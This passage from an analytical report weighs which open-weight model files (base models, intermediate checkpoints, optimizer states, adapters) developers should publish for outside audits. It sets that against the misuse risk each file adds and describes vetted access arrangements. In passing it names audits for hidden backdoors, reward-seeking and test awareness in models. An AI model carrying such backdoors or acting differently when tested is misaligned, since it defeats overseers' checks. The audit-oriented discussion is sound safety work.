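Kimi K3.1 Pro gave auditors a model to compare with Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3" with substantially more post-training compute, including for reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. The two models are the same size. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) lists coding, 3D creation, financial research and long agent tasks as the areas of expanded training.

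If Moonshot trained the new model from the published K3 weights, comparing the two models would show exactly what the new training changed. If it started from K3's unpublished base model, the difference would also include the removal of K3's original post-training. Moonshot's description fits both possibilities, and the company could settle the question by adding one sentence that says which weights it started from.

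The number format is another obstacle. Moonshot AI trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights from supervised fine-tuning onwards. If K3.1 Pro uses the same format, rounding will hide most small changes to individual weights. For example, if neighbouring 4-bit values are 0.005 apart and training raised evenly spread weights by 0.0004, only 0.0004/0.005, or 8%, of the stored weights would change. As with DeepSeek V4, an auditor might still detect a change that runs through a whole matrix, but rounding could easily erase one confined to a few weights.

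### Olmo 3, with its history

The Olmo 3 team set out to publish the model's whole life cycle, including every stage, checkpoint and data point. If an auditor found that Olmo 3 cheats on coding tests, they could test the checkpoint from each stage to find where the cheating began, then search that stage's data for the cause. If the base model already cheated, for example, the auditor could go back to the mid-training data.

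With K3, the same auditor could show that the model cheats and perhaps find the activations involved. By comparing K3 with K3.1 Pro, the auditor might learn whether cheating became more or less common between the two releases. But the auditor could not tell whether K3 learned to cheat from example answers or from reinforcement learning, and could not look up the examples or tasks responsible.

Olmo 3 is also much easier to handle, since 24 checkpoints of its larger model fit in the space of one copy of K3.

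### DeepSeek V4 and other releases with a base

Some developers fall between these two extremes, publishing the models from the beginning and end of post-training but none from the middle. DeepSeek's collection for V4 contains four models, a base and an assistant in each of two sizes. For both sizes, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models, as it had for V3.2. This time it combined their skills through on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns to make them more like what the specialists would write.

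The collection includes none of the specialist models. An auditor who subtracts V4 Pro's base model from the assistant sees the specialists' combined effect, and could not trace a flaw to the specialist it came from.

Auditors have even less access to other companies' teacher models. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an analysis by the software research firm RedMonk, notes that Google distils its open Gemma models from Gemini, which is closed. An auditor with every Gemma checkpoint still could not examine Gemini, from which Gemma may have learned a behaviour.

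Developers sometimes release more versions of small models. Cohere released the base version of Tiny Aya, a model with 3.35 billion weights, and four finished versions, one for languages worldwide and three for the languages of particular regions (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*). An auditor can compare the finished versions with one another as well as with the base, for example to see whether one region's version refuses fewer harmful requests than the others.

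Auditors also need to check that the published weights are those of the product they care about. Qwen says its hosted Qwen3.8-Max is based on the open Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B and has more features. The open version accepts only text and always writes out its reasoning before answering. An audit of the open weights would therefore miss anything specific to images or to answers without written-out reasoning, both of which the hosted version supports.

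### Why developers publish a base, or don't

Developers say they publish base models for customers and researchers who want to build on them. Moonshot AI recommends Kimi-K2-Base to people who want full control over fine-tuning. Qwen intends its 9-billion-parameter base model for fine-tuning, experiments that put examples in the prompt, and other research or development. Neither company mentions safety audits.

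Moonshot and Alibaba don't say why they list no base with their largest models, so the two explanations here are inferences. One possible reason is low demand. The collection page for DeepSeek V4 showed about 11,400 downloads for the Pro base and 2.97 million for the Pro assistant, so the base had 0.4% as many. The Flash base had 0.7% as many as the Flash assistant. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B-Base had about 430,000 downloads in a month, probably because far more people can afford to fine-tune a model of that size. If a developer publishes bases to attract people who build on them, a base with trillions of weights attracts few. Another possible reason is that a strong base could help a rival train a competing assistant.

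A base model can be useful to auditors even if demand for it is low. A few teams would be enough to examine it, and everyone who uses the assistant built from it could benefit from their findings.

### Changes between generations

Moonshot now lists fewer checkpoints with its main model than it did in 2025. It released K2 as a base model and an assistant that July. By November, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* collection (2025) held the base model, two versions of the assistant and a reasoning model called Thinking.

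K2.5 followed in January 2026. According to Raschka, Moonshot built it by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. K2's pretraining used 15.5 trillion tokens, so the K2 base is from roughly halfway through K2.5's pretraining. If it is used as the reference model for K2.5, the difference between the two includes the effects of the second half of pretraining as well as those of post-training.

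K3's model card lists no base model and gives no results for one, whereas K2's card compared K2's base model with those of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta on more than a dozen tests. K3's licence is also stricter than K2's, which required only that very large commercial products display the model's name. Lambert (2026) reports in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, that K3's licence also requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and have more than $20 million in revenue.

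Alibaba never released the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model in 2025, but in August 2026 it published the weights of a model of that class for the first time, the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8. RedMonk notes that this model has a commercially restrictive licence, while the 27-billion-parameter version has a standard open-source one. Outsiders can now inspect a much larger Qwen model than before, but its model card describes only the post-trained version. The small Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, has a public base model.

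DeepSeek published bases for both sizes of V4, so its releases do not show a steady decline. At most, these three companies show that developers no longer routinely release a base with a flagship model. Raschka made a similar remark in February 2026, after Arcee, an American start-up, compared the base of its Trinity Large model with that of the older GLM-4.5. Raschka assumed Arcee used the older model because many companies now share only their fine-tuned models. That is an experienced observer's impression, and nobody seems to have counted how many new releases include a base.

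Outside auditors also have to wait for the weights. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights 12 days later. According to RedMonk, the delay is typically 10 to 14 days for Chinese developers and often a hundred days or more for American ones, if they release the weights at all. RedMonk attributes early delays largely to safety reviews and thinks today's are more likely to have commercial reasons. Until the weights are published, outside auditors can only query a model that people are already using.

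### Training data

Disclosure of training data has declined more clearly, though not all of the decline comes from developers becoming more secretive. *Economies of Open Intelligence* studies downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Trained annotators recorded details of each week's 200 most downloaded models, 2,875 in all. The share of downloads that went to models whose developers disclosed available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

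These percentages are shares of downloads, so they also change when people switch to a different kind of model. Before late 2022, about three quarters of downloads were small text encoders, which sort or index text instead of writing it and were often trained on well-known public datasets. People then moved to large chatbots, which developers had been less open about from the start. The study counts only downloads within a year of a model's creation, so old encoders that automated systems keep downloading do not distort the figures much. The cause of the change hardly matters to an auditor, because the models people now choose are less likely to come with training data to search.

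Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of 16 notable open releases came with the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI asks for. However, the report prints this finding beside the ten criteria of the initiative's older definition for software, which does not cover training data, so it is unclear exactly what test Mozilla applied. The 16 releases also cannot represent every open model, since Mozilla's chief technology officer, in the same report, praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing the weights, data and training code of its model, Apertus.

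### What "open" promises an auditor

Auditors cannot infer from the word "open" which checkpoints a developer has released. Lambert, who helped build Olmo, uses "open weights" for models that anyone can download and run, and "open source" for those that also come with training data and code. Lambert's examples of open source include Olmo, Hugging Face's SmolLM, the community project Marin, and Pythia, a set of research models from 2023. NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall in between because the company releases a good amount of their data but not all of it. Neither definition includes intermediate checkpoints, although several of these projects publish them.

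The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It lists checkpoints from key stages of training and the final optimizer state only as examples of what a developer might include with the weights, so a developer can meet the definition without publishing either.

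The final optimizer state would not help an auditor replay the run in any case, because replay needs the states from earlier in training.

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts releases into three classes, and only the highest, called open science, requires developers to release the training datasets. An auditor who wants to search the data can look for that class.

These labels leave out some useful records. Meta's 2022 language model OPT did not meet Lambert's standard for a fully open model, but Meta published the model's training logbook, which is the kind of record Apollo Research wants auditors to see.

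### Which audits each kind of release allows

| What the developer publishes | What did training change? | When did it change? | Did training run as declared? | What does a fine-tuned copy add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model only (Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B) | Only with a substitute reference | No | No | Yes, if the copy started from the finished model |
| Finished model and base (DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2, Qwen3.5-9B) | Yes, for everything after the base at once | Only whether before or after the base | No | Yes, for copies of either |
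| Every stage, with data (Olmo 3) | Yes, stage by stage | Yes | Only if the files include optimizer states | Yes, for copies of any published checkpoint |

Exact replay remains the preserve of much smaller projects such as Open-1B.

The last column is the most encouraging, because even a developer that publishes only a finished model lets auditors examine the copies that others make from it. Alibaba's choices matter most here. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that its Qwen models were the starting point for 69% of new fine-tunes and adaptations in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. The count includes only those with more than five downloads whose makers named the model they started from. About three quarters of the downloads tracked in the report were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and Alibaba has published at least one recent base model in that size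 range.

If Alibaba stopped publishing its small base models, auditors could still examine models built from its finished assistants. But if a developer had started from an unpublished base model, perhaps under a private agreement, auditors would have no base model to subtract from the developer's version.

### How capable the auditable models are

The best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. A closed model had first reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

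The gap depends on the test. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another index from the same testing company, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Mozilla estimated in September that open models trailed by about 4.4 months in the length of task they could complete.

These figures describe the best models with public weights, and K3.1 Pro has no listed base. The models with a longer public history are weaker. The next table compares DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has a public base, with Kimi K3 and the closed Claude Fable 5. Humanity's Last Exam asks very difficult questions from many subjects, and BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. The scores come from DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's model cards. The companies ran the tests somewhat differently, so small differences in score mean little.

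| Model | What outsiders can download | Humanity's Last Exam | The same, with tools | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Base and finished model | 37.7% | 48.2% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Finished model | 43.5% | 56.0% | 91.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Nothing | 53.3% | 63.0% | 88.0% |

V4 Pro is also the oldest of the three models, so its lower scores are not evidence that publishing a base model slows a developer's progress. Still, an auditor who needs a true base model has to use one that is some months behind the best open-weight models.

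The step down to a model with its full history is much larger. A rough measure is the compute for pretraining and mid-training, which is proportional to the number of tokens times the number of weights that the model uses for each token. The larger Olmo 3 trained 32 billion weights on 5.7 trillion tokens, and V4 Pro used 49 billion on at least 32 trillion:

(49 × 32)/(32 × 5.7) ≈ 8.6

DeepSeek used at least 8.6 times as much compute to train V4 Pro's base model as the Olmo team used to train its base model. This ratio excludes post-training. V4 Pro also has 1.6 trillion total weights to store what it learns.

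This limits what auditors can learn about leading models from fully open ones. Olmo 3 is well suited to testing audit methods, because researchers can check their conclusions against the data. It is a less reliable guide to behaviour that may emerge only in more capable models or after much more reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic detected the growth of reward-seeking in o3 and of test awareness in Claude by using checkpoints that neither company has published.

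## How much each extra file adds to the risk of misuse

A checkpoint that helps an auditor can also help someone who wants to use the model for fraud or hacking. How much it helps depends on what that person can already download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this the marginal risk of a release, meaning the misuse risk it adds to what people can already do with closed models and older technology. If *R* is the risk from everything already public, the marginal risk of a further file *f* is

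*R*(public files and *f*) − *R*(public files)

The same file can therefore add very different amounts of risk. The table uses invented figures on an arbitrary scale.

| Already public | Risk before | Risk after adding the base model | Added by the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 10 | 17 | 7 |
| The finished model's weights | 18 | 19 | 1 |

Moonshot and DeepSeek are in the second row, because anyone can download their finished models. OpenAI was in the first row with o3.

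Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating the marginal risk of a particular kind of misuse. Analysts name the threat and who would carry it out, then describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models. They look for evidence of the risk that open models add, consider how easily new defences could counter it, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. When they applied the steps themselves, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

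Judgements about the risk of misuse go out of date. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had used open models to find software flaws automatically. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

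### Small steps that add up

Measuring only marginal risk can make a long series of releases look harmless. If each release raised the risk by 5% over what was already public, none would look alarming, but 15 would double it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that this can happen when developers compare each model with the most dangerous ones already available, rather than with a world without modern AI. It also reports that developers don't consistently say which comparison they use.

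*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six companies referred to competitors' models in their safety frameworks, explicitly or implicitly. A company could use such a provision to relax its safeguards after a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, but note that two models can do more harm together than either could alone. *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post, objects on moral grounds that "everyone else is doing it" is rarely an acceptable excuse for putting everyone's lives at risk.

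Publishing extra files from one model adds less risk of misuse than publishing a series of ever stronger models. The finished model is usually the most capable version, so publishing its base and four earlier checkpoints does not give anyone a more capable model. There are exceptions, such as a checkpoint with an ability that the developer later removed. A developer should therefore assess all the files together and compare them with what was public on a fixed date. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, points out that nobody can recall released weights. A mistaken release is therefore permanent, while a developer can still publish a withheld file later.

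### Base models

For most open-weight models, releasing the base model as well gives attackers little they could not already get. A base model has had little or no training to refuse harmful requests, but people can already remove the safeguards from public final weights cheaply. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points to thousands of public models altered in this way.

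The base model may also lack dangerous skills that the finished model learned in later training. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro from K3 mainly through more post-training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the score on the company's own hacking test rose from 33.3% to 81%.

A base model adds more risk if the developer has worked hard to make the finished model resist tampering, because the base model has none of that protection. It can also help an attacker work out how the protection works, as Zhong and Raghunathan showed by attacking a hardened model.

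Releasing the base model adds much more risk if the developer has not already published any weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can do none of this for a base model running on someone else's computer, and it cannot take the model back. Casper and colleagues contrast OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, which the company reversed, with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

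A closed model's base checkpoint also saves others most of the cost of pretraining. They would still have to do the post-training, which has grown for recent models, but the base could give them knowledge that no public model contains.

### Earlier checkpoints

Someone who wants to retrain a model for a harmful purpose might find an earlier checkpoint easier to work with than the finished base model. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from one pretraining run of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion weights. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. But after training to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on a test of following instructions, and 2% lower on a test of science questions. It did about as well as a version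 with half as much pretraining.

Springer and colleagues attribute this to growing sensitivity, meaning that the longer a model trains, the more of its earlier knowledge it loses when fine-tuning changes its weights by a given amount. They did not find the drop in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may begin later in larger models.

In a reply, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute most of the growing sensitivity to the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of pretraining. They studied SmolLM3, whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining. Fine-tuning caused much more forgetting in checkpoints saved after the rate began to fall, which suggests that the checkpoint from just before the fall may be the easiest to retrain. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge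 that their evidence does not prove the cause, and most of their models had only 1 to 3 billion weights. The amount of training probably matters too, since Springer and colleagues also saw sensitivity grow in very small models that had each completed a full learning-rate schedule.

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained with and without the final fall in learning rate. The models without it did worse before fine-tuning but better afterwards, when they beat the best alternative by an average of 0.3 points at 1 billion weights and 1.1 points at 8 billion.

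These gains are small, and all three studies measured ordinary skills, not harmful ones. A checkpoint from much earlier in the run would also start out weaker. *EvoLM* (2025) found that checkpoints taken after 20 or 40 billion tokens of a longer run did worse than models whose whole training was planned for that amount. Ordinary interval checkpoints therefore probably add little risk when the finished weights are public, but a late checkpoint is nearly as sensitive as the base model if no weights have been released.

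### Optimizer states

An optimizer state helps someone continue a training run, but it probably saves very little work because Adam's running averages gradually replace old gradients with new ones. After *n* steps, the old average's share of the current one is βⁿ. This share falls below 1% after 44 steps with β₁ = 0.9, and after about 4,600 steps with β₂ = 0.999.

Someone who restarted from the weights alone would therefore have nearly normal averages after 4,600 steps, less than 1% of a run like Olmo 3's, which took more than 600,000. The restart might be rough at first, but Adam's correction for early steps would make up for some of the missing history. Averages based on the old data would be even less useful to someone retraining the model on different data.

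*From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), a speech-recognition paper, warns that two training jobs of 20,000 steps are generally not equivalent to one of 40,000, partly because a restart can rebuild the optimizer state differently. The paper therefore treats each continuation as a separate experiment. Someone who only wants a working model, rather than an exact repeat of the original run, can usually accept such differences.

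The weights that come with the optimizer state add far more to the risk of misuse than the optimizer state itself. A full training state saved before a dangerous ability was removed is dangerous mainly because its weights still have that ability.

### Adapters

The risk from an adapter depends on what its maker trained it to do. An adapter for summarising legal documents adds almost no risk, while one that gives a model a harmful skill puts the result of someone's expertise into a small file that people without that expertise can use.

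The closest evidence comes from image models. Kapoor and colleagues describe how people fine-tuned open image models to produce sexual images of particular people. Once someone shared such a model, non-experts found it much easier to use than older tools such as Photoshop. Kapoor and colleagues think it is generally too late to stop the spread of the original image models, which can run on a phone or laptop, but that crackdowns on versions made specifically for this abuse are feasible and justified. The same distinction makes sense for text models, where an adapter can be worth withholding even when its base model is already widely available.

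Audit research can produce such adapters too. TRACE, which Bao and colleagues built to detect harmful fine-tuning, needs reference adapters trained by its users to comply with harmful requests. An organisation that prepares these adapters for other auditors should not post them publicly. One more would add little risk for a popular model that already has many altered copies, but it might be the first altered copy of a newly released model.

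If the base model is secret, publishing the adapter alone does not give outsiders a working model, though it may reveal something about the base model's structure and the adapter's training.

### Checkpoints from before a removal

The strongest reason to withhold a checkpoint is that it has a dangerous ability which the developer later removed. Suppose a developer trains a model on a broad collection of scientific text, finds that the model can provide too much information about biological weapons, and then uses further training to remove that knowledge. The final model may be fairly safe to publish, but a checkpoint saved before the removal would still contain the knowledge.

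How much risk the earlier checkpoint adds depends on how well the removal worked. If outsiders can easily restore the ability in the final model, the earlier checkpoint saves them only a little effort. If the removal is thorough, the earlier checkpoint may be the only public source of the ability. Current methods are closer to the first case. Casper and colleagues report that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, and that in outside tests the best defences have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. A better method would make the final model safer to publish, but it would also make it more important to protect the earlier checkpoints.

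*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports a rare measurement of the effect of removing dangerous training material. Moonshot found that the model became better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. The company traced this to security material in the general mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release but kept the general coding tasks. It also trained a version with both left in, and tested the two versions on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The next table adds the scores that Constantin gives for two other open-weight models.

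| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, but the released model kept 83% of the unfiltered version's gain over K3. The drop may be partly due to chance. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (7, 17, 18 and 19), so the test probably has 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. If it has 21, the two versions of K3.1 Pro differ by only two tasks, and the released one would do worse by at least that many about one time in three even if the removal had no effect.

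Moonshot may also have removed the security material too late. If K3.1 Pro started from weights already trained on it, the removal only stopped the model from learning more. Hacking skills are also hard to separate from ordinary programming skills, which the company wanted to keep.

Moonshot justified the release with a marginal-risk argument. According to Maier, the company does not want open weights to extend the limits of AI's hacking ability, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been available for at least three months. The estimate of added risk depends heavily on which model is used for comparison. K3.1 Pro solved far more tasks than K3, which Moonshot had published three months earlier, but slightly fewer than V4.1-Flash.

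The unfiltered version beat V4.1-Flash by only 4.8 points, or one task in 21, but that small gap does not show that it is safe to publish. A model that solves 19 of 21 tasks is close to the top of the scale, so this test could not show how much better the unfiltered version might be at harder tasks. It would also be less useful for an audit than its name suggests, because it comes from a separate branch of training. It could show an auditor what the removal changed, but not how the released model developed.

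### Filtering before training

A developer that filters dangerous material out before pretraining has fewer checkpoints to protect. In the earlier example of a run with 50 checkpoints, a behaviour appeared at checkpoint 23 and stayed. If that behaviour were a dangerous skill that the developer removed only after the run, 28 checkpoints would contain it, compared with none if the developer had kept the model from learning it.

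| When the developer acts | Checkpoints likely to have the dangerous ability |
|---|---|
| Filters the data before pretraining | None, if the filter works |
| Filters the data from mid-training onwards | Any whose pretraining data already taught it |
| Removes the ability after training | All of them from when the model learned it until the removal |

A developer may also train an unfiltered model to measure the effect of its filter, as Moonshot did, and would have to protect that model too.

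O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a leading study of this approach, filtered text related to biological threats from the pretraining data. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the compute for training the model, and the model resisted thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Defences added after training have withstood only several hundred. This is still not a high barrier, because Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Getting suitable training data could be the main obstacle, but they say it is unclear how difficult that would be.

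The approach has other limits. The filter also removed many harmless documents, and the filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave it a text containing the answer. A model with web access might find such a text itself, although nobody seems to have tested whether a large model that doesn't know a subject searches as well as one that does.

Filtering does not always work either. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI researchers found it ineffective on gpt-oss. Together, the studies suggest that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and poorly for narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit skills that have both harmful and beneficial uses, such as hacking, but the K3.1 Pro result gives little reason to expect that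 it can.

A developer should therefore test its filtered checkpoints before treating them as safe. If the filter worked, the developer can publish the base and intermediate checkpoints with much less concern about the filtered subject, and auditors lose nothing they need for studying the model's other behaviour.

### Testing for the worst case

Tests of a model as released can understate its risk, because people will modify it. Before publishing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be more dangerous and tested the result. It concluded that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones, open or closed, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model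 whose developer had reported such tests before release.

The same kind of test could directly measure the risk of releasing an extra file. A developer would try equally hard to make dangerous versions of the final model and the earlier checkpoint, then compare the most dangerous version of each. If the versions made from the earlier checkpoint were no more dangerous, publishing it would probably add little risk. The result would depend on how hard the testers tried, and a later method might produce a more dangerous version of either model.

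This comparison changes quickly. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes newer tests in which government agencies had models attempt a simulated attack on a computer network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, which the agencies considered the open-weight model most capable of hacking as of June 2026, reached step 11, and the leading American models reached 28.5. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the step counts understate the gap in ability.

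Epoch AI estimated in October that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model for hacking, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. A checkpoint that would be uniquely dangerous today may therefore add little risk in a year, once stronger models are public. But a developer that waits for others to catch up is relying on the kind of moving comparison that Williams and colleagues warn about.

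### What rivals could gain

Some reasons for withholding files are commercial. With a base model, a rival can skip pretraining and build its own assistant. If the finished weights are already public, the rival can start from those, as Cursor did when it built its coding model on Kimi K2.5. A base model gives the rival more freedom because it lacks the original developer's choices about style and behaviour. The checkpoint from just before the learning rate falls could be even more valuable, if the small gains that Yano and colleagues measured hold for larger models.

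Stage checkpoints reveal more about how a developer trains its models. A rival could compare the checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning to see what that stage improved. It might also recover parts of the training material with the methods auditors use, at least if the training covered a narrow subject.

Moonshot AI says it reworked its reinforcement learning software so that extra compute brings predictable gains, but Maier notes that the announcement does not describe the training data or the amount of compute. Releasing checkpoints from the reinforcement learning stage could matter to Moonshot because rivals would see how quickly each skill improved. They could not simply copy the method, though, because the checkpoints would not show the tasks or software that produced the improvement.

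A developer can protect some of its revenue with a licence, as Moonshot did with K3, instead of withholding files. A licence can deter an established company but will not stop someone who intends to break the law. Developers should therefore say whether they are withholding a file for safety or for commercial reasons, because safety and commercial risks call for different remedies.

### Ranking the files

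The table ranks the files by how much misuse risk each adds when the finished weights are already public. The order is a judgement and could differ for a particular model.

| File | Added risk if the finished weights are public | Added risk if no weights are public | How firm the judgement is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint with a dangerous ability that the developer later removed | Potentially high, and higher the better the removal worked | High | Firm on the reason, but the amount varies by model |
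| Adapter trained for a harmful skill | Potentially high if no similar adapter is public | Little on its own | Moderate, since the best evidence is from image models |
| Base model with no removed abilities | Low, but higher if the finished model resists tampering well | High | Fairly firm for models whose safeguards are easy to undo |
| Other intermediate checkpoints | Low | High for late ones, lower for early ones | Tentative, since the studies used small models and harmless tasks |
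| Optimizer state, apart from its weights | Very low | Very low | Fairly firm for long runs, but based on arithmetic rather than a direct test |
| Adapter trained for a harmless task | Very low | Very low | Fairly firm, if someone has checked what the adapter does |

A base model, stage checkpoint or full training state belongs in the first row, even if it also fits another, when it has an ability that the developer removed from the finished model.

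## Deciding what to publish and what to show only to vetted auditors

A release decision depends on what auditors would gain from a file as well as on how the file ranks for misuse risk. A developer can weigh the two in four steps. It names the question that an auditor would use the file to answer, finds the least revealing file and level of access that could answer it, estimates the risk that this access adds, and then publishes the file, shows it only to vetted auditors, or seals it. Sealing means keeping the file private but publishing its hash, so that anyone who receives the file later can check that it is the original.

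In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues also start from the purpose of an audit and ask how little access would serve it. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model and the finished model. They consider the finished model the most useful, because an auditor can test what it does, and they expect the training procedure to reveal the most trade secrets. They think queries alone are more than enough in many cases. That is reasonable when an auditor is checking, for example, whether a hiring tool discriminates, but not when the auditor is looking for a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Their four options also leave out partly trained models, which an auditor needs to find out when a behaviour appeared.

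| Audit question | File | Least revealing access likely to work | Reason to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did training add an obvious subject or habit? | Reference model | Full logits from the developer's server | The logits show nothing, but the auditor suspects tampering |
| Did training add a hidden backdoor? | Weights of the reference and audited models | Calculations on the developer's machines | The auditor wants to try a method that the machines do not support |
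| When did a behaviour appear? | Stage checkpoints | Queries to each checkpoint | The trait shows only after fine-tuning, as with reward-seeking in o3 |
| Did training run as declared? | Full training states before randomly chosen steps | Replay on the developer's processors | The auditor does not trust those processors or their software |
| What does a fine-tuned copy add? | The adapter and its exact base | A private copy of the adapter, if the base is public | The base was itself a fine-tuned copy |

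Sometimes the auditor needs only a result. If the developer's server does the subtraction for Diff Mining, the tokens whose scores rose most at each position fit in 12 megabytes, and a final count for each of 100,000 tokens fits in 400 kilobytes. But the auditor can't sort the tokens by subject from the final counts alone.

A developer should publish a file that adds little risk, since every later auditor can then use it without asking for access. Showing a file only to vetted auditors makes sense when publishing it would be risky and someone needs an answer from it now. A seal alone is enough for a file that nobody needs yet, such as an interval checkpoint between two stage checkpoints that behave alike.

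### How vetted access works

Bucknall and Trager's 2023 paper *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* examined what access safety researchers needed, partly by interviewing them, and found that needs varied greatly between research areas. It recommended special research interfaces that would let outsiders do more than the public product allows without receiving the weights.

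A server that returns logits is the simplest interface of this kind, but it still carries some risk for the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that outsiders can use logits to infer details of a model's architecture.

Casper and colleagues suggested letting auditors work on the weights themselves in a secure room, or through software that runs the auditors' calculations without letting them copy the model. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) preferred on-site work but called it unfeasible at the time. Seventeen months later, staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, began an eleven-week stay at Anthropic, so at least one large developer has found on-site work feasible.

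For remote work, Tlaie and Farrell list five kinds of technical protection. The table applies them to an audit of a withheld checkpoint.

| Protection | What it would mean for a checkpoint audit |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the test prompts |
| Output privacy | The results do not let the auditor reconstruct the weights |
| Input verification | The auditor can confirm that the server loaded the declared checkpoint |
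| Output verification | The auditor can confirm that the server ran the requested calculation |
| Flow governance | Neither side can change the rules on who sees what without the other |

A limit on how much data can leave the server protects weights well. At 100 megabytes a day, copying a model with 32 billion weights would take 640 days. But at roughly four bytes per token, the same limit would let out about 25 million tokens of the model's written reasoning every day, which a rival could train on. The developer therefore needs a separate, lower limit for text.

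Apollo Research calls this kind of information diffuse, because it is valuable only in bulk. Concentrated information, such as a training trick that fits in two sentences, is much harder to protect. A data limit can't stop an auditor from remembering it, so the developer has to rely on a confidentiality agreement.

Auditors have secrets too. Bucknall and colleagues write *P* for what each side wants to keep private and *R* for what it requires from the other, with *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when both

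*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅  and  *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅

In a checkpoint audit, the auditor may need to run calculations on weights that the developer will not hand over. The developer may want to inspect the auditor's code before it runs on the developer's machines, but a developer that sees the test prompts could train its next model to pass them. Bucknall and colleagues find that existing arrangements rarely protect the evaluator's confidential information.

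### Sealed records

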